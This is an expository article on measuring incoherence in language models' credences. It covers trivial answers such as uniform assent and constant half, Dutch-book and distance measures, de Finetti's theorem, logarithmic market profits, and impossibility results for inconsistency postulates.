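# Measuring incoherence in a model's credences without rewarding trivial answers

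## Credences, coherence and the trivial answers that can pass as coherent

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). We can get a language model's credence by asking it how likely a statement is to be true, or by reading off the probability it puts on the word "yes". Credences are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them, and incoherent otherwise. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that puts 0.7 on a claim being supported and 0.6 on the same claim not being supported. These credences are incoherent because they add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

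Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued in the 1920s and 1930s that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. Researchers now apply this standard to AI models because they can detect incoherence without knowing which statements are true. Whether a model's numbers are beliefs in any deeper sense is a separate question, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) treats coherence only as a property of a model's responses.

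A model's answers can be coherent and still carry no information. For example, a model that answers 0.5 to both "Will it rain tomorrow?" and "Will it stay dry tomorrow?" breaks no law of probability, but its answers don't help someone decide whether to plan a picnic.

### Possible worlds and the coherent set

Take four statements: P, not-P, Q, and "P and Q". P might be "the new bridge will open this year" and Q "the new bridge will come in under budget". A possible world is one complete, logically consistent assignment of true or false to all the statements asked about. Four statements allow sixteen patterns of true and false, but only four of these are consistent, because the truth values of P and Q settle the other two. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the worlds are:

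| World | P | not-P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only P true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Q true | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both false | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Coherent credences come from giving each world a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and taking the weighted average of each column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls such an average a mixture. For example, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 yield credence 0.7 in P, 0.3 in not-P, 0.6 in Q and 0.4 in "P and Q". The coherent set contains every assignment of credences that such weights can produce. It is the convex hull of the possible worlds, here a tetrahedron with one world at each corner.

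Algebra reduces the requirement on these four credences to two conditions, so testing them does not require a search through weights. The credences in P and not-P must add up to exactly 1. The credence in "P and Q" must not exceed the credence in P or in Q, and it must not be less than zero or less than the sum of those two credences minus 1. So someone with credence 0.7 in P and 0.6 in Q can have any credence in "P and Q" from 0.3 to 0.6.

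Because the first condition is an exact equation, the tetrahedron is infinitely thin within the four-dimensional space of possible answers, and almost any noise pushes a model's credences off it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports exact coherence for at most 0.21% of the pairs measured, although modest adjustments were typically enough to reach coherent values. A yes-or-no test would treat these small departures the same as gross contradictions. Researchers therefore use an incoherence measure, a function that is zero for coherent credences and grows as they depart from coherence. Andrews and Sarkar's measure, for instance, is the size of the best available Dutch book, a set of bets at prices equal to the credences that loses their holder money in every possible world.

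### What a test without the truth can establish

Neither of the two conditions above depends on whether P is true. To check them, a tester needs only the credences and the logical relations among the statements, and usually knows the relations from having written the questions. For example, Li and colleagues use three labels, exactly one of which applies to each item, and ask ten questions about which one applies. The laws of probability link the ten answers, so the tester can check them for coherence without looking up the right label.

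This matters most where people cannot grade the answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) considers chess engines that play better than any human and forecasts of events that have not happened yet. In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. Whether or not that forecast is accurate, the model should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the test does not show which.

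If two routes to the same probability give different answers, at least one is wrong, and their errors must together be at least as large as the difference. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven current models this way, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model estimated the probability of an event directly. It also estimated the probability of each hidden cause and the probability of the event given each cause, which together imply a probability for the event. The problems had exact answers, so Potash could compare the disagreement with the real error. Within every model, larger disagreements tended to go with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Potash points out that the arithmetic guarantees some of this correlation, but it still makes the disagreement a usable warning of error where no answer key exists.

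Agreement is much weaker evidence, since two routes can lead to the same wrong number. Fluri and colleagues likewise caution that a model that passes their checks has not earned absolute trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* compares coherence of credences to consistency of ordinary beliefs, and observes that coherence alone permits complete certainty in absurdities. Coherence lacks "an analogue of truth", something that makes credences answerable to the world. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, asks for beliefs that are answerable to other people as well. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, illustrates the same limit with a coherent flat-earther, whom no purely logical set of bets can exploit.

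Coherence is necessary for good credences but not sufficient. The argument that it is necessary rests largely on accuracy dominance, the fact that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate in every possible world. It is not sufficient because some answers are coherent but clearly bad.

### Five trivial answers

A trivial answer is a way of answering that ignores what the statements say about the world. Five serve as test cases here.

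- Uniform assent gives credence 1 to every statement.
- Uniform denial gives credence 0 to every statement.
- Constant half gives credence 0.5 to every statement.
- Even split spreads credence equally over the alternatives in each question, so that each of three options gets one third.
- A single-world answer is certain of one arbitrarily chosen possible world.

The table shows each answer's credences on the four statements, whether the answer is coherent on those statements, and whether it is coherent on a question with three options, exactly one of which is true. For the four statements, the even split assigns 0.25 to each of the four worlds, and the single-world answer uses the world in which P and Q are both true.

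| Trivial answer | P | not-P | Q | P and Q | Coherent on these four? | Coherent on three options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform assent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Uniform denial | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Constant half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Single-world answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Uniform assent fails because its credences in P and not-P add up to 2. Without not-P on the list, it is perfectly coherent, since P, Q and "P and Q" can all be true together. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) encountered a version of this problem in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, where they tested whether a model's confidence in a two-step answer matched the product of its confidence in the steps. When the model stated its confidence in words or numbers, the two differed by only 0.060 on average.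 But the model claimed near-certainty almost everywhere, and the product of two numbers near 1 is also near 1. When they estimated the same model's confidence from how often repeated answers agreed, the average difference was 0.257.

Denying every statement is also incoherent, because the credences in P and not-P then add up to 0 instead of 1. Models can tend towards this. Li and colleagues read credences from the first word of the answers of Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, and found that it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

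Constant half passes on the four statements, but only one choice of weights produces it. That choice puts 0.5 on the world where P and Q are both true, 0.5 on the world where both are false, and nothing on the other two. Constant half therefore implies certainty that the bridge will either open this year and be under budget, or neither open this year nor be under budget. Nobody who answered 0.5 out of ignorance would mean that. Constant half fails on three exclusive and exhaustive options, because the credences add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

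The even split fixes that fault by construction, but it can still be inconsistent when two questions divide the same possibilities differently. It gives option A a probability of one half when the question is "Is it option A?", with yes and no as the alternatives, and one third when the question is "Is it A, B or C?"

No list of questions will reveal incoherence in the single-world answer, because every statement is either true or false in the chosen world and gets a credence of 1 or 0 accordingly. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is coherent about any set of events. The single-world answer is the only one of the five that takes some work, because the answerer has to follow the logic connecting the statements, though it doesn't require any knowledge of the stock market.

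### Why logic cannot single out the true world

The single-world answer succeeds because of a limit on every score of this kind. Suppose a tester asks about n logically independent statements, meaning that the truth or falsity of some of them never settles any of the others. There are 2^n ways to assign true or false to the statements, and because they are independent, every assignment is consistent and is therefore a possible world.

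Each of the 2^n worlds can be read as a set of credences, with 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. These credences are coherent because they match the probability distribution that puts all its weight on that world, so any incoherence measure gives them a score of 0. Only one of the worlds is actual, but a score computed from credences and logic alone would be the same whichever one it was, so it cannot be used to identify the actual world.

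With 20 independent statements, there are 1,048,576 ways to assign each statement a credence of 0 or 1 and get a perfect coherence score, and only one of them matches the truth. Adding negations or conjunctions of these statements doesn't change the number, because the original statements already determine their truth values. Logical connections among the original statements do reduce it. If P implies Q, the two statements have three possible combinations of truth values instead of four. But the number falls to one only when logic alone settles every statement, and then a tester who had worked out the logic would already know the answers.

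A score could be designed to rank some worlds above others, such as those in which fewer statements are true, but it would rank them the same way whatever the facts were. This would help only if the ranking happened to be correct, and the ranking would then be information about the world, which the score was supposed to work without.

The limit also applies to credences that stop short of certainty. Imagine a list of independent statements together with their negations. One model gives 0.9 to every truth and 0.1 to every falsehood, and a second model does the reverse. Both are perfectly coherent, and logic alone provides no way to tell the well-informed model from the one that has everything backwards. To separate them a tester has to bring in something from outside, such as a few anchor questions, whose answers are known.

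### Honest ignorance and answering without reading

A credence of 0.5 is sometimes the right answer. Suppose a model is asked whether an invented character's ball is in her left-hand or right-hand box, and the story gives no relevant details. The best available credence is 0.5, and 0.95 would be worse. Dragonevskiy takes this view when training models, and counts 0.5 as the honest reply for statements about fictional things with no settled answer. The even split has a similar defence. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as objective Bayesians, hold that a rational person should fit credences to the evidence and otherwise spread them evenly over the basic outcomes.

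A model may give 0.5 to the box question because it doesn't have the answer, or because it gives 0.5 regardless of the question, even to "Paris is the capital of France". A single answer can't distinguish these cases, but the pattern across questions can, because honest credences move away from 0.5 on questions the model can answer. Dragonevskiy compared credences about real and fictional facts in several small open models, using a scale on which a credence of 0.5 scores 0 and a credence of 0 or 1 scores 1. SmolLM3-3B scored between 0.34 and 0.48 higher on real facts than on fictional ones, as one would hope. Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 almost everywhere and showed almost no incoherence on the main measure. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of its apparent coherence was misplaced confidence.

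This comparison requires judging which questions are answerable, but it doesn't require an answer key. It would still miss a model that was confidently wrong about real facts and suitably unsure about invented ones.

Calibration does not rule out trivial answers either. A model is calibrated when 80% of the statements to which it gives credence 0.8 are true, and likewise for every other credence. Matta and colleagues note that a constant credence equal to the overall share of correct answers is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish any answer from any other. On a list that pairs every statement with its negation, exactly half the entries are true, so a constant credence of one half is both perfectly calibrated and coherent on each pair.

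### Scoring credences against the truth

The Brier score is the usual way to grade credences once the truth is known. It is the mean squared difference between the credences and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower is better. Philosophers often write it as a negative sum, so that higher is better, but this doesn't change the ranking on a fixed list of statements. The trivial answers score as follows on the four statements about the bridge in each possible world.

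| Trivial answer | Both true | Only P true | Only Q true | Both false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform assent | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Uniform denial | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Constant half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Even split | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single-world answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |

The single-world answer passes every coherence test, but its Brier score can be anywhere from perfect to the worst possible, depending entirely on luck. Constant half scores 0.25 in every world and on every list, which makes it a convenient benchmark. In Andrews and Sarkar's study, fifteen models forecast the next day's stock returns with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, so none of them beat constant half by much. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but the differences in accuracy were small even though incoherence varied by a factor of about 100.

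The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a penalty for inaccuracy whose expected value is lowest when one reports one's real credence. Suppose someone's real credence in a statement is p and they report x. The penalty is (1 − x)² if the statement is true and x² if it is false, so they expect a penalty of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x². The slope of this expression with respect to x is 2(x − p), so the expected penalty falls until x reaches p and rises after that.

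Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. With a penalty equal to the distance between the report and the truth value, a person with credence 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1. Training a model on that penalty would push it towards turning every leaning into a certainty, which is a step towards the single-world answer. Partly for this reason, philosophers who argue from accuracy to the laws of probability now mostly assume strictly proper rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes. Under a strictly proper rule, reporting anything other than the real credence raises the expected penalty.

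## Betting loss and distance as measures of incoherence

A tester who doesn't know the truth cannot use the Brier score, but can still look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in "the new bridge will open this year" and also 0.6 in "the new bridge will not open this year". They consider $0.60 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the bridge opens this year, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If they buy both tickets, they pay $1.20 and collect $1, so they lose $0.20 whether or not the bridge opens.

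The size of the guaranteed loss looks like a natural measure of incoherence. To use it as one, we have to limit the bets, and the choice of limit affects how badly uniform assent scores compared with milder faults.

### De Finetti's theorem

A bet with stake b on a statement with credence c costs bc, and it pays b if the statement is true. The buyer therefore gains b(1 − c) if the statement is true and loses bc if it is false. A negative stake means selling the bet. The holder, the person whose credences are being tested, considers these prices fair and so accepts either side of any such bet.

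De Finetti's theorem states that credences are coherent exactly when no Dutch book against them exists. Coherent credences come from a probability distribution, so every bet priced at these credences has an expected payoff of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of bets. A combination that lost money in every possible world would have a negative expected payoff, so no Dutch book against them exists. The converse, that a Dutch book exists against any incoherent credences, follows from a proof given below.

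The theorem only sorts credences into coherent and incoherent. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) ask whether rounding probabilities to two decimal places is as bad as rounding them to ten, since both can produce incoherent betting odds. For example, someone who gives three equally likely options 0.33 each has credences that add up to 0.99, so an opponent can buy a $1 ticket on each option for $0.99 in total and collect $1.

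The raw loss doesn't show which rounding is worse, because it grows with the stakes. The two-decimal rounding loses $10 on tickets that pay $1,000, and the ten-decimal rounding loses the same amount if the tickets pay $100 billion. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that language models state, treats them as a yes-or-no diagnosis.

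### Dividing the loss by the amount at risk

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, solve the scaling problem by treating each bet as an investment. They divide the guaranteed loss by the amount invested, which they call the escrow. Doubling every stake doubles both the loss and the escrow, so the ratio stays the same.

The amount invested depends on whose money we count. When the holder buys a $1 ticket for $0.60, the holder can lose $0.60, while the opponent who sells it can lose $0.40. *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), by the same three researchers, therefore distinguishes the holder's rate of loss from the opponent's rate of profit. Their later work adds a neutral viewpoint, which counts the full $1 stake.

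We also need a way to combine the amounts at risk in several bets. Seidenfeld and colleagues list conditions that any such method must meet, such as that the order of the bets must not matter, a bet with nothing at risk must add nothing, and the total must not exceed the sum of the separate amounts. Many methods meet these conditions. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, concentrate on the two extremes, adding the amounts and taking only the largest. With three viewpoints, these two methods give six measures. The table gives the largest rate for a statement and its negation under each measure.

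| Amount the loss is divided by | Credences 0.6 and 0.6 | Uniform assent (1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Holder's risk, added up | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| Holder's risk, largest bet only | 0.33 | 1 |
| Opponent's risk, added up | 0.25 | No finite value |
| Opponent's risk, largest bet only | 0.5 | No finite value |
| Stakes, added up | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Stakes, largest bet only | 0.2 | 1 |

Uniform assent has no finite score when the opponent's guaranteed profit is divided by the amount the opponent risks, because an opponent who sells a $1 ticket for $1 risks nothing. Uniform denial has no finite score either, because the opponent can buy tickets for nothing.

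Counting the opponent's risk can also have the odd effect of leaving a credence out of the score. In an example from the 1999 paper, the holder gives three exclusive and exhaustive options credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. An opponent who sells equal tickets on all three earns 0.5 while risking 1.5, a return of one third. Selling tickets on only the first two earns 0.3 while risking 0.7, a better return of three sevenths, so the score takes no account of the credence in the third option.

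The score also depends on the number of options. If the loss is divided by the total stakes, uniform assent scores 0.5 on two exclusive and exhaustive options, 0.67 on three and 0.9 on ten, while uniform denial scores 0.5, 0.33 and 0.1. This makes some sense, because only one of the ten options is true, so denial is wrong about just one. But a tester who asks many-option questions will rate uniform assent as very incoherent and uniform denial as nearly coherent, even though both answers are trivial.

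De Bona and Staffel prefer to divide by stakes because the other viewpoints handle logically certain statements badly. Suppose the holder has credence 0.9 in a statement that must be true. The opponent buys a $1 ticket for $0.90 and is sure to collect, so the holder loses $0.10. That is also the most the holder could lose, so the rate of loss is 1. With credence 0.1, the holder loses $0.90, which is again the most they could lose, so the rate is still 1. Dividing by the stake instead gives 0.1 and 0.9, which separates the small error from the large one.

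Seidenfeld and colleagues use the neutral viewpoint to study uncertainty about mathematics. The sixth decimal digit of pi is 2 in every possible world, so any credence below 1 in that statement is incoherent. Someone who has not done the calculation might reasonably give each of the ten digits a credence of 0.1, but on this measure a credence of 0.1 in the correct digit scores 0.9, while constant half scores 0.5. The tester needs the right answer to calculate the score for statements like these, which removes the main practical attraction of measuring incoherence.

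### The largest profit under a cap on total stakes

Dividing by total stakes is equivalent to letting the opponent stake at most one unit altogether and finding the largest profit they can guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar calculate their measure this way. Write cᵢ for the credence in statement i and wᵢ for its truth value, 1 or 0, in world w. Let bᵢ be the opponent's stake on statement i, which is negative when the opponent sells. The problem is then to choose the stakes and a number t so as to

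maximise t

subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(wᵢ − cᵢ) ≥ t in every possible world w,

and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum in the first constraint is the opponent's profit in world w, so the opponent is guaranteed a profit of at least t. Absolute values are not linear, but we can remove them by splitting each stake into non-negative amounts bought and sold. This makes the problem a linear program, in which a linear quantity is maximised under linear constraints. There is one profit constraint for each possible world, so 20 independent statements produce more than a million constraints.

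Small cases can be solved by hand. For credences of 0.6 in P and 0.6 in not-P, the two profit constraints are

0.4b₁ − 0.6b₂ ≥ t if P is true,

−0.6b₁ + 0.4b₂ ≥ t if P is false.

Adding the two inequalities gives −0.2(b₁ + b₂) ≥ 2t, so t is at most −0.1(b₁ + b₂). The cap on stakes limits this to 0.1, which the opponent reaches by selling half a unit of each bet.

The nearest coherent credences to 0.6 and 0.6 are 0.5 and 0.5, so each credence has to change by 0.1, which is also the guaranteed profit. The largest guaranteed profit always equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, where distance is the largest change to any single credence. Andrews and Sarkar prove this in three steps, using the minimax theorem.

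1. Fix the stakes. The guaranteed profit is the profit in the worst world for the opponent. It is also the lowest expected profit under any probability distribution over the worlds, because an average cannot be lower than its lowest entry, and a distribution can put all its weight on the worst world. Under a given distribution, the expected value of wᵢ is the probability of statement i, which we can call qᵢ. These probabilities are coherent credences, and by varying the distribution we can reach every point of the coherent set. The opponent's best guaranteed profit is therefore the maximum over stakes b of the minimum over coherent q of Σᵢ bᵢ(qᵢ − cᵢ).

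2. Treat this as a game in which the opponent chooses b to make the sum large and a second player chooses q to make it small. It might seem to matter who chooses first. The minimax theorem says that it does not, provided that the sum is linear in each player's choice and that each player chooses from a closed, bounded and convex set. Both conditions hold here, so we can take the minimum over q last instead of first.

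3. Let the second player choose q first. The opponent now has one unit to stake and knows q, so the best plan is to put the whole unit on the statement with the largest gap between qᵢ and cᵢ. This earns exactly that gap. The second player, anticipating this, chooses the coherent q whose largest gap is smallest.

The result is

largest guaranteed profit = minimum over coherent q of the maximum over i of |qᵢ − cᵢ|.

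This also proves the harder half of de Finetti's theorem. If the credences are incoherent, every coherent q differs from them somewhere, so the right-hand side is positive and the opponent has a Dutch book.

One of Andrews and Sarkar's examples shows both sides of the equation. GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 that a stock's return would fall in two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 that it would fall in the combined range. The first two probabilities add up to only 0.7833. An opponent can buy one third of a unit on each smaller range and sell one third of a unit on the combined range. The payouts cancel in every world, which leaves a profit of about 0.011. Raising each of the first two probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent.

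Thinking of the profit as a distance makes the measure's behavior easier to see. Rounding to four decimal places moves each credence by at most 0.00005, so rounding alone cannot produce a profit larger than that. If a model's credences are averaged over several runs, the score of the averaged credences is never higher than the average of the separate runs' scores, because the coherent set is convex. Adding statements to the list can raise the score but never lower it.

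### A cap on each stake separately

Suppose that instead of one unit for all the bets together, the opponent may stake up to one unit on every statement. This corresponds to dividing the loss by the largest stake. The first two steps of the proof work as before, but the third changes. Once q is known, the opponent no longer has to choose between statements. The best plan is to buy a full unit wherever qᵢ is above cᵢ and to sell a full unit wherever it is below, and this earns every gap at once. The largest guaranteed profit is now

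minimum over coherent q of Σᵢ |qᵢ − cᵢ|,

which is the smallest total amount by which the credences must change. A cap on the sum of the squared stakes would instead give ordinary straight-line distance, whose square is the distance that goes with the Brier score.

We can call the two measures the largest change and the total change. The table compares them on some simple cases.

| Credences | Largest change | Total change |
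|---|---|---|
| Constant half on one pair, P and not-P | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 on one pair | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 on each of two independent pairs | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Uniform assent on one pair | 0.5 | 1 |
| Uniform assent on two independent pairs | 0.5 | 2 |
| Constant half on three exclusive and exhaustive options | 0.17 | 0.5 |

If a model assents uniformly to one pair, an opponent can sell it half-unit bets on P and on not-P, receiving 1 and paying out 0.5. A second pair gives the opponent more places to bet, but under a cap on total stakes it does not increase what they can earn. So the largest change stays at 0.5 however many contradictions uniform assent produces, while the total change grows with each one.

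The total change is a poor guide to repairing incoherent credences, because there may be many nearest coherent points. To make uniform assent coherent on one pair, we could move to 0.5 and 0.5, to 1 and 0, or to anything in between, and the total change would be 1 each time. In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) show that the nearest point is unique when the penalty for changing each credence is strictly convex, meaning roughly that each further bit of change adds more to the penalty than the last. This condition holds for squared differences but not for the absolute differences that make up the total change.

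### Overall incoherence and the worst contradiction

Some philosophers have tried to grade incoherence without using bets or distances. Zynda (1996), in *Coherence as an ideal of rationality*, argues that people who fall short of perfect coherence can still be closer to it or further from it. Zynda's measure is qualitative, so it ranks people's credences without assigning them numbers. People rank higher when a larger part of their credences is coherent taken by itself.

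Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, objects that Zynda's ordering ignores how far the numbers are from coherence. Suppose one person has credences of 0.5 and 0.51 in P and not-P, and another has credences of 1 and 1. In both cases, each credence is coherent alone but the two together are not, so the ordering ranks a rounding error as equally incoherent with uniform assent. Zynda recognised that credences very close to a probability distribution could do badly on this measure, and regarded closeness as a separate sense of coherence that also deserved study. Closeness matters more for scoring models, because small departures from coherence are common.

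Staffel wants a measure of the overall degree of incoherence. It has to reflect the size of each departure from coherence, and it has to count every departure, including those smaller than the worst one. Dividing the betting loss by total stakes fails the second requirement. Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in P, 0.5 in not-P and 0.9 in a statement that is logically certain. The largest change needed for coherence is 0.1, and it comes entirely from the certain statement. If this person corrects the credence in not-P to 0.4, the score remains 0.1 even though one of the two faults has gone. The total change needed, by contrast, falls from 0.2 to 0.1.

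Staffel calls this the swamping problem, and it can reverse a ranking as well as produce ties. The largest change is 0.1 for a person whose only fault is a pair at 0.6 and 0.6, but 0.09 for someone with a hundred independent pairs at 0.59 and 0.59, so the second person counts as more coherent. Staffel concludes that the cap on each stake, with its matching measure of total change, is better for measuring overall incoherence.

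The largest change is still useful. A tester who wants to know whether a model ever contradicts itself badly may prefer it because many small errors cannot inflate it. The total change also grows with the length of the list, so testers must divide it by the number of statements to compare lists of different lengths. They can then lower a model's score just by adding questions on which it is coherent.

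In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek (2022) raises a more basic objection to the idea that smaller betting losses make credences better guides to action. In the example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads, but he has credence 0.2 in both heads and tails. His guaranteed loss is 0.3 per unit staked, and moving both credences towards 0.5 steadily reduces it to zero.

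Now suppose Joshua must choose between two options. One pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the other pays −1 on heads and 6 on tails. Given the coin's real chances, the second option has the higher expected payoff, 4.6 against 3.8. Joshua picks it if he relies on his credence of 0.2 in heads, but he picks the first if that credence rises above one third. So moving to constant half removes every Dutch book but replaces his one correct credence with a wrong one. Joshua should instead have raised his credence in tails to 0.8, but neither the betting loss nor the distance to the coherent set can show this, because neither depends on what he knows about the coin.

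### Three requirements that no measure can meet together

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in probabilistic logic, where a database may contain probabilities that no single distribution could satisfy. They evaluate measures of inconsistency against general requirements called postulates, three of which seem modest.

- Consistency: the score is zero exactly when the probabilities are consistent.
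- Continuity: a very small change in the probabilities produces only a very small change in the score.
- Independence: removing a statement that plays no part in any contradiction leaves the score unchanged.

The independence postulate needs a definition of when a statement plays no part in a contradiction. The usual approach is to find every minimal inconsistent set, which is a set of probability statements that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is removed. A statement that belongs to no such set is treated as playing no part in a contradiction.

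*Measuring Inconsistency in Probabilistic Knowledge Bases* (2012) lists all three postulates among the properties of a measure based on the smallest adjustments that restore consistency. But De Bona and Finger (2015), in *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, find that the three are incompatible. An example with the bridge shows why. Suppose someone has these credences:

- 0.59 that the bridge will open this year
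- 0.60 that it will open this year and come in under budget
- 0.20 that it will open this year and not come in under budget

The first two credences contradict each other, because the bridge cannot be more likely to open under budget than to open at all. The third credence is consistent with either of the others alone. The only minimal inconsistent set is therefore the first two, so the third counts as innocent. By independence, we can delete it without changing the score.

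Now let the credence that the bridge will open rise gradually from 0.59 to 0.60. The contradiction between the first two credences shrinks and disappears, so by continuity and consistency their score must approach zero. By independence, the score for all three credences must also approach zero. But at 0.60 the three credences are still inconsistent, since the credences in the two ways of opening add up to 0.80. Consistency requires a score above zero there, and continuity prevents the score from jumping. So no measure can satisfy all three postulates.

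The total change does not satisfy independence. At 0.59, deleting the supposedly innocent third credence reduces the total change from 0.21 to 0.01. This seems right, and it suggests that the definition of innocence is wrong. De Bona and Finger likewise conclude that minimal inconsistent sets are unsuitable for analysing probabilistic inconsistency. They propose weakening independence by considering how the probabilities would have to change to become consistent.

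Super-additivity, another postulate in the 2012 paper, requires two separate lists to score at least as much together as the sum of their individual scores. The largest change violates this requirement, because two independent pairs that score 0.1 each also score 0.1 together. The total change meets it here, giving 0.2 for each pair and 0.4 for both.

### Betting in a market where prices move

All these measures use fixed prices, so they need a cap to keep the loss finite. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, let the price move instead. They treat a model's credences as the opening prices in a logarithmic market, where buying a bet raises its price. A trader who moves the price of a statement from c to p earns log p − log c if the statement is true and log(1 − p) − log(1 − c) if it is false, with natural logarithms. Trading beyond a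 certain point reduces the guaranteed profit, so the maximum can be finite without a cap.

For a statement and its negation we can find this maximum exactly. Let the model's credences be a in P and b in not-P, and suppose the trader moves the prices to p and 1 − p. The trader then earns

2 log p − log(a(1 − b)) if P is true,

2 log(1 − p) − log((1 − a)b) if P is false.

Raising p increases one of these and decreases the other, so the guaranteed profit is highest when they are equal. Solving for p and substituting it back gives

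profit = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

The table compares this profit with the two distances.

| Credences in P and not-P | Largest change | Total change | Logarithmic profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.057 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Infinite |

Paleka and colleagues chose this measure partly because linear measures treat credences of 0.5 in P and 0.6 in not-P the same as credences of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.1. But someone with credence 0.89 in P should have credence 0.11 in not-P, which is eleven times 0.01. The logarithmic profit is more than five times as large for the second pair as for the first. They count a check as failed when the profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly the profit for 0.5 and 0.6.

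The logarithmic profit is also, loosely, a distance to the coherent set. Hess and Levine study binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a single statement is q log(q/c) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − c)). This is the extra surprise that someone with credence c should expect if the real probability is q. If we add this up over P and not-P and choose the coherent q that minimizes the total, we get exactly the formula above.

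The divergence is not symmetric, so Hess and Levine also consider a version with q and c swapped. The swap makes little difference for small inconsistencies, and credences of 0.6 and 0.6 score about 0.04 either way. But the swapped version gives uniform assent on a pair a finite score of 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Hess and Levine explain this version by treating each credence as a frequency observed in a set of trials. Ten successes out of ten would be unlikely if the real probability were one half, but not impossible. When the credences are instead prices or forecasts, a credence of 1 in something false is an unlimited error, and the original version gives an infinite score.

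### How the measures rank uniform assent

On a single pair, all the numerical measures give uniform assent a worse score than credences of 0.6 and 0.6, but they diverge on longer lists. The table gives scores for four models answering a hundred independent pairs of a statement and its negation.

| Model's answers | Largest change | Total change | Logarithmic profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform assent | 0.5 | 100 | Infinite |
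| Coherent except for one pair at 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | Infinite |
| Coherent except for one pair at 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 on every pair | 0.05 | 10 | 1.0 |

Of the total change, the largest change and the logarithmic profit, only the total change separates a model that agrees with everything from a model that contradicts itself once in a hundred pairs. The largest change is the same for both because the opponent has only one unit to stake. The logarithmic profit is infinite for both because adding coherent pairs doesn't make it finite. Zynda's ordering ranks the model that agrees with everything below the model with one contradiction, but ties it with a model that gives 0.55 to everything, since these two are both coherent on any selection that includes no more than one statement from each pair.

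The total change also has a weakness here. It scores the model with a slight excess on every pair ten times worse than the model that is certain of both a statement and its negation. Whether that is reasonable depends on the purpose of the test. A general tendency to overstate probabilities by 0.05 may matter little to someone reading a single forecast, while one flat contradiction could badly mislead them.

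The logarithmic profit also can't be averaged over a set of questions if some scores are infinite. A tester can avoid infinite scores by replacing every credence of 1 with 0.99 and every credence of 0 with 0.01, but the score for uniform assent then depends on the replacement. The score is 3.2 per pair if 1 is replaced with 0.99 and 5.5 if it is replaced with 0.999, although the model's answers are the same.

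## What accuracy-dominance arguments show, and what they leave out

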